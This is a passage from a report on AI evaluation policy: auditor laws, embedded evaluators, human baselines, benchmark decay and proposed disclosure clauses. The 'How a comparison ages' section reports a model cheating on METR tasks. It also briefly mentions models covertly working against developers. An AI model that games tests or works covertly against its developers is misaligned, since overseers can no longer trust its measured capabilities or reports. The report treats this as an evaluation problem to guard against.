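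The 2025 version of California's AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report misconduct by them. The 2025 version of the state's SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify models and given developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits. That defence would have given developers a strong incentive to seek certification, but also an incentive to choose the least demanding certifier. A common minimum standard for human baselines would limit how far certifiers could compete by lowering their requirements.

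Companies have moved sooner than the laws. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model is not enough, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. A human comparison finished just before release may come too late to address the risks of internal use, because staff may already have used the model for months.

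In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun receiving this access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. SecureBio is well placed to run the Virology Capabilities Test on new models because it helped create the test, but someone else should check the experts' average score.

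OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In the newsletter article *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but judges that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

Whether Accenture counts as an independent evaluator depends on how independence is defined. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that it could plausibly meet that test. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators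 should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would probably fail that stricter test. The stricter test is better for checking a human baseline because a valued business partner has a reason to avoid embarrassing its client.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims. Apollo Research designed this approach for the risk that models covertly work against their developers, but it would suit human comparisons too. An evaluator testing a claim such as "generalists with this model do not match specialists" knows which records to request and which result would refute it. All these arrangements are still voluntary, and a company can limit what evaluators see, so evaluators should also report what they could not check.

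### How a comparison ages

In June 2026, METR published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The figures differ because METR used three ways of scoring runs in which the model cheated. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, succeeding honestly four times, failing honestly four times and cheating twice. Its success rate is 40% if the cheating runs count as failures, 50% if the evaluator excludes them and 60% if they count as successes.

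With the curve and the *β* of 1 used earlier, moving from 40% to 60% on a task of fixed length would multiply the horizon by 2.25. METR's highest value is at least 24 times its lowest, probably because its test has too few long tasks to show where such a strong model starts to fail. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 24 is about a year and a half of progress. Two of the three values also exceed 16 hours, above which METR considers its measurements unreliable.

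A company with a threshold of 40 hours, one working week, could therefore report that the model was below it or far above it, depending on how it scored the cheating runs. METR discarded human attempts in which people used forbidden AI tools, so excluding the model's cheating runs would treat humans and the model alike. Counting those runs as failures is better when the claim is that the model can do a job, because an employer wants the work done properly. For decisions about safeguards, a range this wide is a reason to act and to build longer tasks. The company should choose the scoring rule before it sees the three numbers.

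The answer key can also contain errors. Epoch AI's June 2026 revision of its FrontierMath test addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In Epoch AI's contest between teams of mathematicians and o4-mini, the model led the average team by only 3 points. One problem was worth 4.3 points, so correcting a single answer could have put the average team ahead. If the contest problems had errors at the same rate as the full set, about ten would have needed correction.

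Epoch AI could re-mark the teams' old answers where only the official answer had changed, but people would have to retry any question that had itself changed. An evaluator who saves only the final scores can't do either, and would have to discard the baseline or keep using one with known errors.

### What to compare with once experts are behind

Some expert baselines are no longer useful because models have outscored every expert in them. GPT-5.5 exceeded all the expert scores on SecureBio's question sets, although its results on practical computer tasks were less conclusive. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels in ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions. Anthropic skipped a set of automated AI research tests for Mythos 5.1 because recent models had exceeded the best human scores on many of them.

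**AI-assisted people** are one replacement. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns models that can substitute for scarce specialists. To test this, the company paired each of five PhD biologists with an expert in using language models. The pairs had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Two pairs included a plant disease specialist, and three included a general microbiologist. The specialist pairs scored slightly higher overall, but one generalist pair beat a specialist pair on every measure.

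This design addresses the right question for that threshold, but five teams are too few to answer it. Even if the two specialist teams had taken the top two places, there would have been a one-in-ten chance of that result by luck, because there are ten ways to choose two teams from five. Every team also had the model. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without it, but there was no group working without it to test that opinion. A better study would have more teams and include specialists who used only an older model.

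**Earlier models** are much cheaper to compare with. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2 partly because it had not significantly improved on the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5 below that threshold. Any mistake in the judgement about Mythos 5 therefore carries over to Mythos 5.1, and small gains can add up from release to release, which STREAM calls a "ratcheting" effect. The best fixed comparison would be a stored model whose effect on people has already been measured in a trial.

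**Measured outcomes**, such as Anthropic's test for a sustained doubling in the pace of AI research, have no maximum score. But Anthropic removed many of its measurements from the public version of its August risk report, so outsiders cannot check them. It was less confident than before that the risk was low, partly because the task-based tests had reached their limits and partly because it saw early signs of acceleration. Outcomes also become known late. They are more useful for a company monitoring its own research than for decisions about biological misuse, where the closest safe equivalent is success at a harmless laboratory task.

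Expert ratings can fill some gaps, but they are noisy. On Anthropic's 0-to-4 scale for how much Mythos 5.1 helped, two chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it zero, so an average of the three ratings would not reflect any of the experts' views.

### Are the people who write hard tests too scarce?

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that tests for the strongest models will become ever more expensive to replace, because so few people can write questions that are hard enough. They describe a model's score as its true quality *q*, plus a systematic bias, plus random noise *e* divided by the test's validity *B*:

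score = *q* + bias + *e*/*B*

Validity is the sum of what each question contributes:

*B* = Σ *w* × φ(*θ* − *c*) × (1 − *z*)

Here *w* is a question's weight, *θ* is its difficulty and *c* is the ability of the best models. The curve φ is highest when *θ* and *c* are equal, so questions that are far too easy or too hard contribute little. The value of *z* rises from 0 to 1 as a question leaks into training data or developers learn to optimise for it.

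Suppose a test has three unleaked questions of equal weight, with difficulties 1, 2 and 3, and φ is the bell-shaped curve exp(−*x*²/2). When the best models have an ability of 3, *B* is 1.74. When their ability reaches 5, *B* falls to 0.15 and the noise becomes about twelve times as large.

Actual scores behave differently near the maximum, where they vary less. A model that scores 99% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 1 point, compared with 5 points at 50%. But near the maximum, a large improvement in ability raises the score by only a fraction of a point. The formula therefore describes the lost information reasonably well, but it would be a poor way to calculate a confidence interval.

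A test that no longer separates the best models can also still support a decision. Suppose a policy requires safeguards for any model that outperforms virologists, and the leading models all score far above them. The test is enough to show that the policy applies to all of these models, provided its answer key is sound and the questions have not leaked. But it can't show whether a model has reached a higher threshold, such as being able to replace a world-leading specialist. Evaluators need new questions for that.

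The evidence that suitable question writers are scarce comes from micro1, a company that supplies professionals for AI training and evaluation. Its workers generally earn more per hour there than in their main jobs, and this premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. If the easiest tasks paid 10% more than a person's main job, the hardest would pay 38% more, so an hour of work on them would be about a quarter more expensive. This supports the claim that cost rises with difficulty, but Esposito and Zhang's argument also requires the cost to rise at an increasing rate, which they assume in their model. Most of the work was probably not writing test questions, and micro1 benefits commercially if people believe its experts are scarce.

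A test can also be hard for models without requiring rare professional knowledge. ARC-AGI-3 uses games that members of the public can learn, yet the best models scored below 1% when it launched in March 2026. Six months later, OpenAI reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, although ARC Prize's standard setup gave 62.7%. The test lost value quickly, as Esposito and Zhang would predict, but a shortage of elite experts had not made it hard to build. The correct answers in Dyno's tasks came from laboratory measurements, so no expert had to know them. Such tasks depend instead on unpublished data, which is scarce.

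Their policy proposal is stronger than their evidence on cost. They would keep live questions secret but publish how the test's owners choose experts, check for leaks and retire old questions. The test would have independent governance and public funding. A regulator could adopt most of this for human baselines. But their model treats publishing questions only as a source of leaks and optimisation, so publishing can only reduce validity. It leaves out the readers who would find mistakes. FrontierMath kept most of its problems private, which limited how many mathematicians could notice the errors.

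Those errors matter more as models improve. Suppose 5 of 100 official answers are wrong, and a model solves 99% of the sound questions. It will be marked wrong on about one sound question and all five faulty ones, so most of the questions that still look hard just have wrong official answers. Before using a test, its owners should have a second group of specialists solve the questions independently. They can publish questions after retiring them.

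### Model clauses

The following clauses are original to this report and do not come from any law or standard. They are for a developer that wants to show that its model does not give dangerous help to a defined group of people.

1. *Comparator.* The developer shall compare people from the threat scenario who have the model with similar people who do not. It shall state their training, time and budget, and list the tools available to both groups, including AI models, as of a named date.
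2. *Sample.* Before recruiting, the developer shall calculate how many people it needs for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest gain that would matter. It shall exclude its own staff and count everyone who starts.
3. *Decision rule.* Before testing, the developer shall give the auditor the largest gain it will tolerate and its rules for scoring dropouts and cheating. It shall add safeguards unless the whole 95% confidence interval lies below that gain.
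4. *Disclosure.* The developer shall publish everything STREAM requires for full credit on a human baseline, whatever the result. It shall give sensitive details to the auditor, and keep the raw answers and the tested model for five years.
5. *Audit.* The auditor shall hold no shares in the developer, have no other significant business with it and have had no part in building the test. It shall receive a fixed fee, have the right to rerun the model and re-mark answers, and publish what it checked and what it could not.
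6. *Expiry.* The result shall expire after 12 months, or earlier if people in the comparison gain access to much better tools or a review finds errors that could change the decision. An expired result may still justify safeguards but may not clear a model.

The sample clause is the most expensive to meet. As given earlier, detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes 715 people per group. Four developers running separate trials, each with its own control group, would need 5,720 people in total. A joint trial with one shared control group would need 3,575.

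The expiry clause is more lenient when an old result is used to justify precaution than when it is used to clear a model, because the two uses carry different risks. The virologists' score of 22.1% is still good enough to show that a model scoring 58% knows a great deal of virology, and a somewhat better-equipped group of virologists would be unlikely to change that. But a developer could not safely use the same figure to clear a model that scored 15%, because people who might misuse the model can now use other AI systems alongside it.
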